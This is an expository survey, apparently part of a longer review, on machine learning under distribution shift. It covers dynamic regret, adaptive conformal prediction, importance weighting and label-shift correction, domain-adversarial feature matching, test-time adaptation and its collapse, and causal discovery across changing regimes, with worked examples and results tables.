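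Zhang and colleagues showed that a learner can keep dynamic regret low without knowing the speed of change in advance. They use algorithms with low static regret on every interval, whatever its length. Some of these intervals will have about the right length for the actual speed of change, so dynamic regret is also low. For convex costs, it comes within a factor of log^(1/3) T of the best rate. This result assumes that the learner sees the whole cost function after each choice. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives an algorithm that sees only noisy costs for its own choices and doesn't need to know V. It reaches the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of dimensions.

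Other theorists measure change by the path length P, the total distance the best choice moves. According to *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026), the first bound for general convex losses, from 2003, was (1 + P)√T. Later researchers reduced it to √((1 + P)T), at first only when P was known and then, in 2018, when it was unknown.

*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) extends this to noise whose variance may be infinite. The algorithm runs learners that restart at intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and weights them by past performance. A million steps require 21 learners. The algorithm works without being given the path length, the noise level or the size of the slopes, and for any given type of noise its regret stays within a constant factor of the best possible. That factor can be large, since one version of the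 guarantee allows at least 60 times the best possible regret, so the result is more informative about how regret grows than about its size. It is still unknown whether the factor has to increase as the path gets longer.

### Intervals that correct themselves

Many users need a range as well as a single prediction, for example an interval that contains the outcome 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* builds such intervals around any model's predictions. It measures how far each past prediction was from the outcome, takes the 90th percentile of these distances, and extends the interval by that amount on both sides of the new prediction. This gives 90% coverage if old and new cases come from the same distribution, but drift can make the intervals too narrow or too wide.

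Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the percentile after every case. Let α be the intended miss rate, here 0.1, and let errₜ be 1 if the outcome at step t falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The method uses the percentile 1 − αₜ, where

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by one ninth as much. The table shows how αₜ changes over three misses and one hit.

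| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| After a miss | 0.0955 | 0.055 |
| After a second miss | 0.0910 | 0.010 |
| After a third miss | 0.0865 | −0.035 |
| After a hit | 0.0870 | −0.030 |

With γ = 0.005, the three misses raise the percentile only from 90 to 91.35. With γ = 0.05, they make αₜ negative, so the interval includes every possible value for seven steps.

These extreme intervals are what guarantees the long-run coverage. If αₜ is below 0, the interval can't miss, so αₜ must rise. If αₜ is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ must fall. Each step changes αₜ by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

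$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

and therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the guarantee holds for any kind of drift, even with a useless model. But the guarantee tightens slowly. With γ = 0.005, the miss rate can still be up to 18 percentage points off target after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. With γ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points after 1,000 cases, but the intervals vary much more. Gibbs and Candès's theory suggests a larger γ when the ideal αₜ changes faster.

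They tested the method with γ = 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a forecasting model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. Over every two-year period, coverage stayed near 90%, with deviations about as large as chance alone would produce. Without the correction, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

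### Good coverage on average

Average coverage of 90% can hide long periods of poor coverage. Intervals that cover 95% of outcomes on 900 calm days and 45% on 100 turbulent days average exactly 90%, but they fail when people need them most. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe how a method could also reach 90% without telling the user anything, by giving an interval that includes every value 90% of the time and an empty interval 10% of the time.

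One response is to prove guarantees for shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès's original paper did this, but required a known amount of drift, a specific model of how the data change and a prediction model that is never refitted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes all three requirements. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead revises past residuals and prediction sets to speed up adaptation. It leaves the update of αₜ unchanged, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

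Liang and colleagues instead measure, at each step, how far the chance of covering the next outcome, given everything seen so far, is from 90%. They add up the absolute gaps, so gaps of opposite sign can't cancel. Their algorithm keeps the width threshold fixed and counts how often it covers the outcome. If the count over any recent stretch is too far from what 90% coverage would give, the algorithm starts again with new data. With N abrupt changes over T steps, the total gap grows as √((N + 1)T). Under smooth drift, it grows as √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the total change in the distribution of scores. Both rates are the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need N or K as inputs.

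This guarantee requires the cases to be independent, which is doubtful for data such as stock prices. The alarm threshold in the proof is also very high. If every interval missed in a stretch beginning around step 1,000, it would still take nearly 6,000 misses to trigger an alarm, although the algorithm also recalculates the interval width on a schedule. A practical version would need a lower threshold.

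Holding the average too close to its target can make coverage unstable. If every interval has exactly a 90% chance of covering the outcome, the number of misses in a million cases varies by chance around 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 always keeps the number within 19 of 100,000. To do this, it has to widen the intervals after a run of misses and narrow them after a run of hits, even when those runs are due to chance.

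*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows how strict a long-run coverage limit can be before it worsens coverage on data without drift. The limit keeps the average miss rate over T steps within κ/T^β of its target, where κ is a constant and a larger β makes the limit stricter. When β is at most 1/2, a method can meet the limit on any data, and its total coverage gap on data without drift can still grow at the same rate as ordinary conformal prediction's. When β is above 1/2, that gap must grow at least as fast as T^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant γ corresponds to β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating however long it runs.

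Gui and colleagues' alternative uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the next hit or miss could break the limit. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 cases without drift, it accumulated a smaller total gap than a version of adaptive conformal inference whose steps shrink over time, at all three values of β they tried. But each override gives either every possible value or an empty set, the uninformative answers that Liang and colleagues warned about. Overrides would probably become more common under drift, because the ordinary intervals rely on all past cases. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep intervals informative under drift while enforcing a limit on long-run coverage.

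## How can a model adapt when the new data have no labels?

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model may have thousands of scans of its own patients but no confirmed diagnoses for months. The scans show how P(X) differs from that of the training data, but they contain no direct information about P(Y | X). Any method of adapting to them therefore has to assume something about how inputs and outcomes are linked.

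### Identical data, opposite answers

An example from Ben David and colleagues shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a blood value runs from 0 to 1, and a model can choose only one cut-off, calling patients ill below it and healthy above it. In the old data, the values are spread evenly, and patients are ill below 0.7, healthy between 0.7 and 0.9, and ill again above 0.9. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of patients above 0.9. All the new patients have values above 0.9.

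If the new patients are ill, like the old patients with similar values, the cut-off at 0.7 misclassifies them all. Giving more weight to the old patients who resemble the new ones moves the cut-off to 1 and removes these errors. But if the new patients are healthy, the original cut-off is right about all of them and reweighting makes every prediction wrong. The old records and the new blood values are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which cut-off is right.

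The covariate shift assumption, that P(Y | X) stays the same, rules out the second case only if exactly the same inputs recur. Ben-David and colleagues place the old values above 0.9 at odd multiples of a tiny step and the new ones at even multiples. No new value has occurred before, so both sets of labels are compatible with an unchanged P(Y | X). Whatever predictor an algorithm produces, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Practical methods avoid this problem by also assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

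The limit also applies to choosing which input variables to use in each environment, as Zuo and Wang (2026) do in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. They show that unlabelled data cannot determine which variables to use when two shifts change the inputs in the same way but different variables work best under each shift.

### Covariate shift: weighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, a predictor h has the same average error r(x) on cases with input x in both environments. Its error in the new environment is therefore

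$$R_{\text{new}}(h)=\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,r(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old environment, with each case weighted by w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x). *Importance weighting* trains a model to minimise this weighted error on the old, labelled cases. It requires that every input possible in the new environment was also possible in the old one.

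In the opening example, 60% of clinic A's patients tested positive, compared with 20% in the covariate-shift version of clinic B. Positive cases from clinic A therefore get a weight of 20/60 = 1/3, and negative cases get a weight of 80/40 = 2. Clinic A's rule was wrong for 25% of positives and 12.5% of negatives, so its weighted error is 0.6 × 1/3 × 25% + 0.4 × 2 × 12.5% = 15%. This matches the rule's actual error at clinic B, though the calculation uses no diagnoses from there.

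When inputs have many variables, counting how often each input occurs isn't feasible. A common solution is again to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability s of being new, the input's weight is s / (1 − s). For example, an input with s = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

### When a few cases carry most of the weight

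Correct weights give the right error on average, but the estimate from one dataset can be very noisy. The *effective sample size* indicates how noisy:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all n weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. If instead 990 of 1,000 cases have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90, the effective sample size is about 12, and the model mostly learns the peculiarities of those ten cases.

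The effective sample size shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) consider d independent, normally distributed variables with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean of every variable shifts by λ, the effective share of the sample is exp(−dλ²). For a shift of half a standard deviation, that is 78% with one variable, 8% with ten and 0.005% with 40. With 40 variables, a million examples would have an effective sample size of about 45. In their simulation, the outcome depended on only one variable, but decision trees trained with the exact weights got worse as irrelevant variables were added.

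Maia Polo and Vicente then tested ten real datasets, most of which they padded with random variables to reach 32 variables each. Selecting the informative variables before weighting gave lower errors than weighting on all of them, often much lower even when the all-variable method used the true weights. The small effective sample was therefore a bigger problem than errors in estimating the weights. The experiment favoured selection, since it added useless variables and kept only the simulated shifts that did the most harm. Selection is also risky because removing variables may make P(Y | X) differ between the two environments.

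*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a formula for how much irrelevant variables increase the excess error. In its example, each irrelevant variable that shifts multiplies the main part of this error by 1 + τ²/3, where τ measures the size of the shift. Ten such variables with τ = 0.5 would more than double it. The paper proposes computing the importance weights from a learned summary of the inputs that leaves the irrelevant variables out.

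Other remedies reduce noise but introduce some bias. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) discusses clipping, which caps large weights, and tempering, which usually means raising all weights to a power below 1. Taking the square root of each weight in the example above increases the effective sample size from 12 to 167, though the weights no longer match the new environment exactly. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages models instead of relying on one, because it is uncertain how strong the correction should be.

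Sometimes it is better not to weight. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tried several kinds of weights, including trimmed ones, for predicting students' maths scores in a different population. The shift was moderate, and the noise the weights added outweighed the reduction in bias, particularly for flexible models. This fits Storkey's argument that a model able to express the true P(Y | X) needs no correction.

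Importance weights may have no lasting effect on large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), the weights strongly affected standard networks early in training, but after enough training, most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 made no visible difference. This is probably because a network that fits every training example correctly has little error left to reweight. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

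### Label shift: correcting the count of positives

Under label shift, a fixed classifier flags the same share of ill people and the same share of healthy people as before. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and it flags 55% of the new patients. If π is the share of new patients who are ill, then

$$0.55 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi=\frac{0.55-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=0.5$$

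Half of the new patients are ill. If the old share was 10%, each ill patient in the old data should get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each healthy one a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. One can retrain the model with these weights, or use them to correct its predicted probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{5p}{5p+0.56(1-p)}$$

A patient whom the old model gave a 10% chance of being ill now has a 50% chance.

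Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of old cases that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let μ list the share of new cases that the classifier puts in each class. The weights w then solve Cw = μ. In the example:

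$$\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.18\\0.01&0.72\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0.56\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.55\\0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

The method works only if label shift holds, every class in the new data appears in the old data, and C is invertible. With two classes, C is invertible as long as the classifier flags ill and healthy people at different rates, even if it is biased or inaccurate. The number of input variables doesn't matter, because the method estimates one weight per class instead of one per input.

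A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new patients, chance moves the flagged share by about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 gives an error of 2.2 points in the estimated share of ill patients. A classifier that flagged 55% of ill and 45% of healthy people would give an error of 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that likewise grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

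*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with an older one based on maximum likelihood. The older method starts from the old class frequencies, corrects every predicted probability as above, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. It uses more information than a count of flags, but it depends on good calibration because it takes the classifier's probabilities as correct.

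As with clinic B's 360 positive tests, the answer depends on the assumption. If this is really covariate shift, only about 19% of the new patients are ill, not 50%. An impossible result can at least reveal a problem. For example, if the classifier flagged only 15% of the new patients, the formula would put the share who are ill at −7%, which would be hard to explain by chance in a large sample.

### Matching features across environments

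Another method, *representation matching*, trains a neural network to turn inputs into features that have the same distribution in both environments. One well-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), attaches two classifiers to the features. One predicts the outcome on old cases, and the other is trained to distinguish old cases from new ones. Training adjusts the features so that the first classifier does well and the second does badly.

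The justification comes from the three-term error bound introduced earlier. In the form given by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and leaving out a term for finite samples, every predictor h in a family satisfies

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

The distance d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the family, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single predictor in the family achieves on the two environments.

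Matching reduces d, and ordinary training reduces the first term. But changing the features also changes λ, which is unknown without new labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which matching raises it from 0 to 1:

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | spread evenly from −1 to 0 | spread evenly from 1 to 2 |
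| Class 1 | above −0.5 | below 1.5 |
| Feature | input + 1 | input − 1 |
| Features | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Class 1, by feature | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Before matching, the rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every old and new case correctly. After matching, the old and new cases have the same feature distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier that gets every old case right gets every new one wrong.

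Matching feature distributions also fails when classes differ in frequency. Suppose 10% of old patients and 50% of new ones are ill. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both groups, any classifier using them flags the same share of patients in each. Flagging 10% misses many ill patients in the new group, while flagging 50% gives many false alarms in the old group. Whatever share the classifier flags, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind.

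They also trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the old one kept rising. An engineer without labels for the new collection could not measure accuracy on it, and so would not know when to stop training.

### Results on spurious correlations

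*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested matching on digit images and on datasets with spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the background usually reveals whether a picture shows a land bird or a waterbird. In CelebA, gender correlates with hair colour, and in Coloured MNIST, colour correlates with the digit. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute. The researchers trained on three groups and used the smallest as the new environment.

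The table gives percentage accuracy on the new data. MK-MMD is a matching method that uses maximum mean discrepancy. The digit tasks had 100 unlabelled new images per class.

| Task | ERM | DANN | MK-MMD | Kim and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits (MNIST) | 59.6 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST to postal digits | 63.4 | 82.0 | 63.3 | 92.1 |
| Postal digits to MNIST | 60.4 | 74.8 | 57.6 | 90.3 |
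| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 87.3 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 23.5 | 27.7 | 85.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

DANN helped on all three digit tasks but lost about 12 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Kim and colleagues explain that matching tends to align the spurious attributes, such as backgrounds, instead of the features that define the class. Class frequencies probably contributed too. Each group contains only one class, so the new data lacked the training data's mix of classes.

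Their own method uses provisional labels instead of matching features. It fits classifiers to ten random subsamples of the old data and combines their predictions to label the new cases. It then trains a model to do well under the worst combination of these classifiers and under small changes to the new features.

The large gains warrant some caution. The new Waterbirds images all show waterbirds, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. The researchers also tuned every method with a few labelled images from the new group. When they tuned their own method without such labels, it still reached 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA, well above ordinary training. On Coloured MNIST, no method without new labels exceeded 7.5%, but one trained on labelled images from the new group reached 73.1%.

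### Updating the model while it is in use

Importance weighting and representation matching need the old data when the new data arrive, but *test-time adaptation* needs only the trained model, which it updates on each batch of unlabelled cases. Examples in a prompt can also adapt a model, but they usually include the correct answers.

The simplest version changes only how the network normalises its internal signals. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of each signal and divide by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. If the new images are darker or noisier, the stored values no longer fit, so the method recalculates them from the current batch. A widely used method called TENT does this too, and also adjusts the scale and offset of each signal to make predictions more confident. For a batch of B cases, it reduces the average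 *entropy*

$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p(c\mid x_i)\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

where c runs over the classes. A prediction of 60% to 40% between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Reducing entropy only improves accuracy if confident predictions are more often right.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both versions on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy in per cent was:

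| Severity | No adaptation | New normalisation only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but the new normalisation alone accounted for 12.2 of these. The gains were largest for noise, at about 28 points, and smallest for weather effects, at about 5. Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time, leaving few errors to correct.

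### How adaptation collapses

Entropy is calculated without the correct labels, so a model can reduce it without becoming more accurate. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two such shortcuts. A network can multiply all its raw scores by a constant greater than 1, which can turn a 73% prediction into a 99% one without changing the chosen class. It can also assign every case to the same class. If it does so with complete confidence, the entropy is zero, but the accuracy on a balanced test with ten classes is 10%.

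Errors can push a model towards the second shortcut. *CAMA* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, shows that corruption squeezes image features closer together and biases predictions towards some classes. Minimising entropy strengthens this bias by making the predictions more confident. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, the shift can merge clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and greater confidence then reinforces the wrong grouping.

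These updates accumulate on long streams, and *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall to a few per cent and stay there. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 consecutive batches with six alternating corruptions, but a much longer or faster-changing stream could still cause collapse. Small or unbalanced batches are also risky. If a batch contains mostly one class, its average reflects that class as well as the corruption, so normalisation may remove information the model needs.

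One response is to learn only from cases that seem reliable. EATA, an extension of TENT, skips cases whose predictions have high entropy and cases that resemble earlier ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha's version skipped so many cases that its accuracy differed from that of normalisation alone by only 0.09 points on average. *RDumb++* (2026) notes that such filtering slows collapse but does not prevent it when corruptions change quickly. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) filters cases, favours solutions where small parameter changes barely affect the entropy, and penalises features that become too alike.

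*CAMA* instead adds a term to the objective that discourages predictions from concentrating on one class. It prevented collapse wherever entropy minimisation had caused it, and beat earlier methods in all but one combination of model and benchmark. The added term hinders adaptation if it is too strong and allows collapse if it is too weak.

A cruder solution is to restore the original model regularly. RDumb does this about every 1,000 steps, which makes adaptation much more stable over long data streams. But a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation or leave a collapsed model running until the next reset. *Dynamic Duos* runs two models side by side and resets each one separately. It tracks a label-free indicator of each model's reliability and restores that model's original parameters when the indicator's recent average falls far enough below its longer-term average.

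## Can a causal graph be recovered while it is changing?

A causal graph shows which relationships a given change can disturb, but most algorithms that learn graphs from data assume the distribution is constant. Even when it is, many of them can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because they rely on independence tests and the two variables are correlated either way. With more variables, the tests can orient some arrows but usually not all. A change in the distribution can resolve this ambiguity, provided it affects only part of the system.

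### How a change reveals direction

Suppose that X causes Y through the equation Y = X + noise. X and the noise are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An equation that produces X from Y would then fit the data exactly as well as the true one. Now the variance of X rises to 4, while the equation for Y stays the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 4 |
| Slope when predicting Y from X | 1 | 1 |
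| Variance of Y that X leaves unexplained | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 5 |
| Slope when predicting X from Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance of X that Y leaves unexplained | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. This takes only one change if X causes Y, but two if Y causes X, because both P(Y) and P(X | Y) would have to change. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, whatever form the equations take, when X causes Y a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X) alters both P(Y) and P(X | Y), unless the effects cancel exactly. So if only one mechanism has changed, the true direction is the one that needs only one change.

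### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

This reasoning rests on two assumptions. The *principle of independent mechanisms* holds that a change in one mechanism neither affects the others nor gives any information about them. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that few mechanisms change at once. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states this hypothesis cautiously, saying that small changes in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

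If the hypothesis is true, causal models are also easy to update, because only the changed parts need adapting. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for them. In the example, a model built on X → Y needs one new number, the variance of X, while a model built on Y → X needs three.

If the hypothesis is false, the causal direction may be impossible to determine. When P(X) and P(Y | X) both change, each direction requires two changes, so counting changes doesn't distinguish between them. The COVID-19 pandemic may have been a shift of this kind, since it changed who went to hospital and how hospitals worked at the same time.

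If the mechanisms also change in a coordinated way, the method can give the wrong answer. Suppose the variance of X rises from 1 to 1.75, while the slope and the noise variance in the equation for Y both rise from 1 to 1.43. Predicting X from Y still gives a slope of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 0.5, so the data look as if Y caused X and only P(Y) had changed. The principle of independent mechanisms excludes such coincidences by assumption.

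When changes are sparse, comparing environments in pairs can reveal a causal direction that comparing them all at once does not. Suppose the variance of X is 1 in environment A and 4 in B and C, and the slope of Y on X is 1 in A and B and 2 in C. Across all three environments together, both mechanisms vary whichever way the arrow points, so counting changes gives a tie. But A and B differ only in P(X), and B and C only in P(Y | X). Over the three pairs, X → Y requires 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 changes and Y → X requires 6. Perry and colleagues call this count the *mechanism shift score*. They prove that the true graph always has the lowest score, and that with enough sparsely changing environments it is very likely to be the only graph with that score. They assume that the same graph holds in every environment and that no hidden confounder varies within an environment.

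Sometimes people only need to know which mechanisms changed, for example to find the cause of a fault in a factory. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds these changes without learning a full graph for each environment. The algorithm looks for a variable that has no effects in any environment, tests whether its mechanism changed, removes it and repeats with the rest. It assumes that noise is added to each equation, and its guarantee doesn't cover changes in the noise alone.

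### Time as an extra variable

Pooling data from different periods can create false links. Two unrelated variables that both rise over the years, for example, are correlated in the pooled data. Pooling can also mislead methods that find the direction of causation by checking whether the noise is independent of the supposed cause. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the slope of the effect on the cause is 0.3 in one dataset and 0.7 in another. The check works in each dataset separately but fails on the merged data, because a single regression line leaves errors that depend on the cause.

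Their method, CD-NOD, adds a variable C to the graph that records the time or the environment of each case. Two variables that are related only because both change over time become independent once C is known. The method has four main steps:

1. Link every pair of variables, and link C to each of them.
2. Remove the link between C and a variable if the two are independent given some set of other variables. The variables still linked to C have changing mechanisms.
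3. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of other variables, which may include C.
4. Use the changes to orient the remaining links.

Suppose C is linked to X, and X to Y, but C is not linked to Y. If Y varies over time but becomes independent of C once X is known, the change reaches Y through X, so X causes Y. If Y is independent of C even when X is not known, then Y causes X.

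If the mechanisms of both X and Y change, CD-NOD relies on the principle of independent mechanisms. It measures how strongly changes in P(X) depend on changes in P(Y | X), does the same for P(Y) and P(X | Y), and picks the direction with the weaker dependence. In the example, suppose the variance of X, v, and the slope, b, vary independently over time. The variance of Y is then b²v + 1, and the slope for predicting X from Y is bv / (b²v + 1). Both depend on b and v, so they usually change together. This comparison can find the direction when counting changes gives a tie, but it needs many changes to measure the dependence.

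CD-NOD handles gradual change and doesn't require dividing the data into periods. It also tolerates hidden confounders whose values are fixed once the time or environment is known. But it produces one graph for the whole dataset and marks the mechanisms that change. It doesn't show whether a changing link disappears at times or only gets weaker.

### When nobody knows the regimes

Some systems switch between *regimes*, each a set of time points that share one causal graph. A regime need not be continuous, since a computer network, for example, may return to its normal regime after a fault. If the regimes are known, one can learn a graph from each. If they are unknown, the problem is circular, because learning the graphs and finding the regimes each depend on the other.

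*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods for time series. Some allow only delayed effects, which is a problem when measurements are infrequent, because an effect that takes a minute looks simultaneous in hourly data. Methods also differ in whether they allow the causal order to change between regimes, for example from X causing Y to Y causing X.

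| Method | Regimes | Same-time effects | Causal order can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PCMCI+ | supplied by the user | yes | yes |
| RPCMCI | learned | no | yes |
| CASTOR | learned | yes | yes |
| SPACETIME | learned | yes | no |
| Zan and colleagues' method | learned | yes | yes |

CASTOR also learns the number of regimes. RPCMCI and Zan and colleagues' method need the user to supply it.

Some of these methods are available in standard software. Fesanghary's comparison in *Causal-TS* (2026) lists RPCMCI and J-PCMCI+ in the Python library Tigramite, and CD-NOD in causal-learn. Fesanghary's own library first detects possible regimes, then learns a graph for each.

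The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis can also guide methods that learn several graphs at once. Binish, Ahadh and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)*, fit one graph per regime and penalise differences between successive graphs. They report that this gives more accurate graphs than fitting a single fixed graph. However, the test favoured their method, because they gave it the times of the changes and each simulated graph differed from the previous one by only a few links, such as one removed and one added.

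### Learning graphs and regimes in turn

Zan and colleagues' algorithm, RCBNB-MB, alternates between the two halves of the circular problem:

1. Assign the time points to regimes at random.
2. Learn a causal graph from the points in each regime. Independence tests find the links, and the order in time orients the delayed ones. The algorithm orients same-time links by checking in which direction the noise is independent of the cause.
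3. In each regime, fit a predictor for every variable.
4. Move each time point to the regime whose predictors have the smallest total squared error there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 20 times in the main experiments.

The algorithm runs from many random starts, 50 in the simulations, and keeps the result with the lowest total error. In symbols, step 4 assigns time t to the regime k that minimises

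$$\sum_{j}\left(x_t^j-\hat h^{j,k}\right)^2$$

where x is the observed value of variable j and ĥ is the prediction for it in regime k. Suppose Y is about 0.8X in one regime and about −0.8X in the other. If X is 1 and Y is 0.7, the squared errors are 0.01 and 2.25, so the point clearly belongs to the first regime. If X is close to 0, both regimes predict almost the same Y. The algorithm therefore also limits the number of switches between regimes, so that neighbouring points help to settle such cases.

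Earlier methods predict each variable from its direct causes. Zan and colleagues predict it from its *Markov blanket*, which consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. This makes the assignment less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. If the algorithm reverses the arrow X → Y, X is no longer listed as a cause of Y but remains in Y's Markov blanket.

The method assumes that:

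- the user knows the number of regimes;
- each regime has a minimum number of time points, which is 18 for six variables with delays of one step;
- the graph is constant within each regime, and at least one variable has a different Markov blanket in any two regimes;
- the regime itself is the only hidden confounder;
- the equations are of a kind that allows the noise to reveal direction, which rules out linear equations with normal noise.

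Even under these assumptions, Zan and colleagues can't guarantee that the procedure ends at the true regimes and graphs.

They tested it on 50 simulated datasets with two regimes and 50 with three. Each dataset had six variables, 600 time points, linear equations and regimes of equal length. The table gives the share of time points assigned to the wrong regime and the F1 score of the graphs. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found, and a perfect graph scores 1.

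| Method | Wrong regime (2 regimes) | F1 (2 regimes) | Wrong regime (3 regimes) | F1 (3 regimes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCBNB-MB | 1.27% | 0.73 | 0.81% | 0.66 |
| RCBNB with direct causes only | 1.27% | 0.69 | 2.93% | 0.65 |
| RPCMCI | 1.26% | 0.57 | 0.35% | 0.55 |
| RPCMCI with Markov blankets | 0.24% | 0.57 | 0.39% | 0.54 |
| CASTOR | 20.07% | 0.12 | 14.17% | 0.11 |
| J-PCMCI+ | – | 0.41 | – | 0.37 |
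| CD-NOD | – | 0.34 | – | 0.31 |
| Random graph | – | 0.29 | – | 0.28 |

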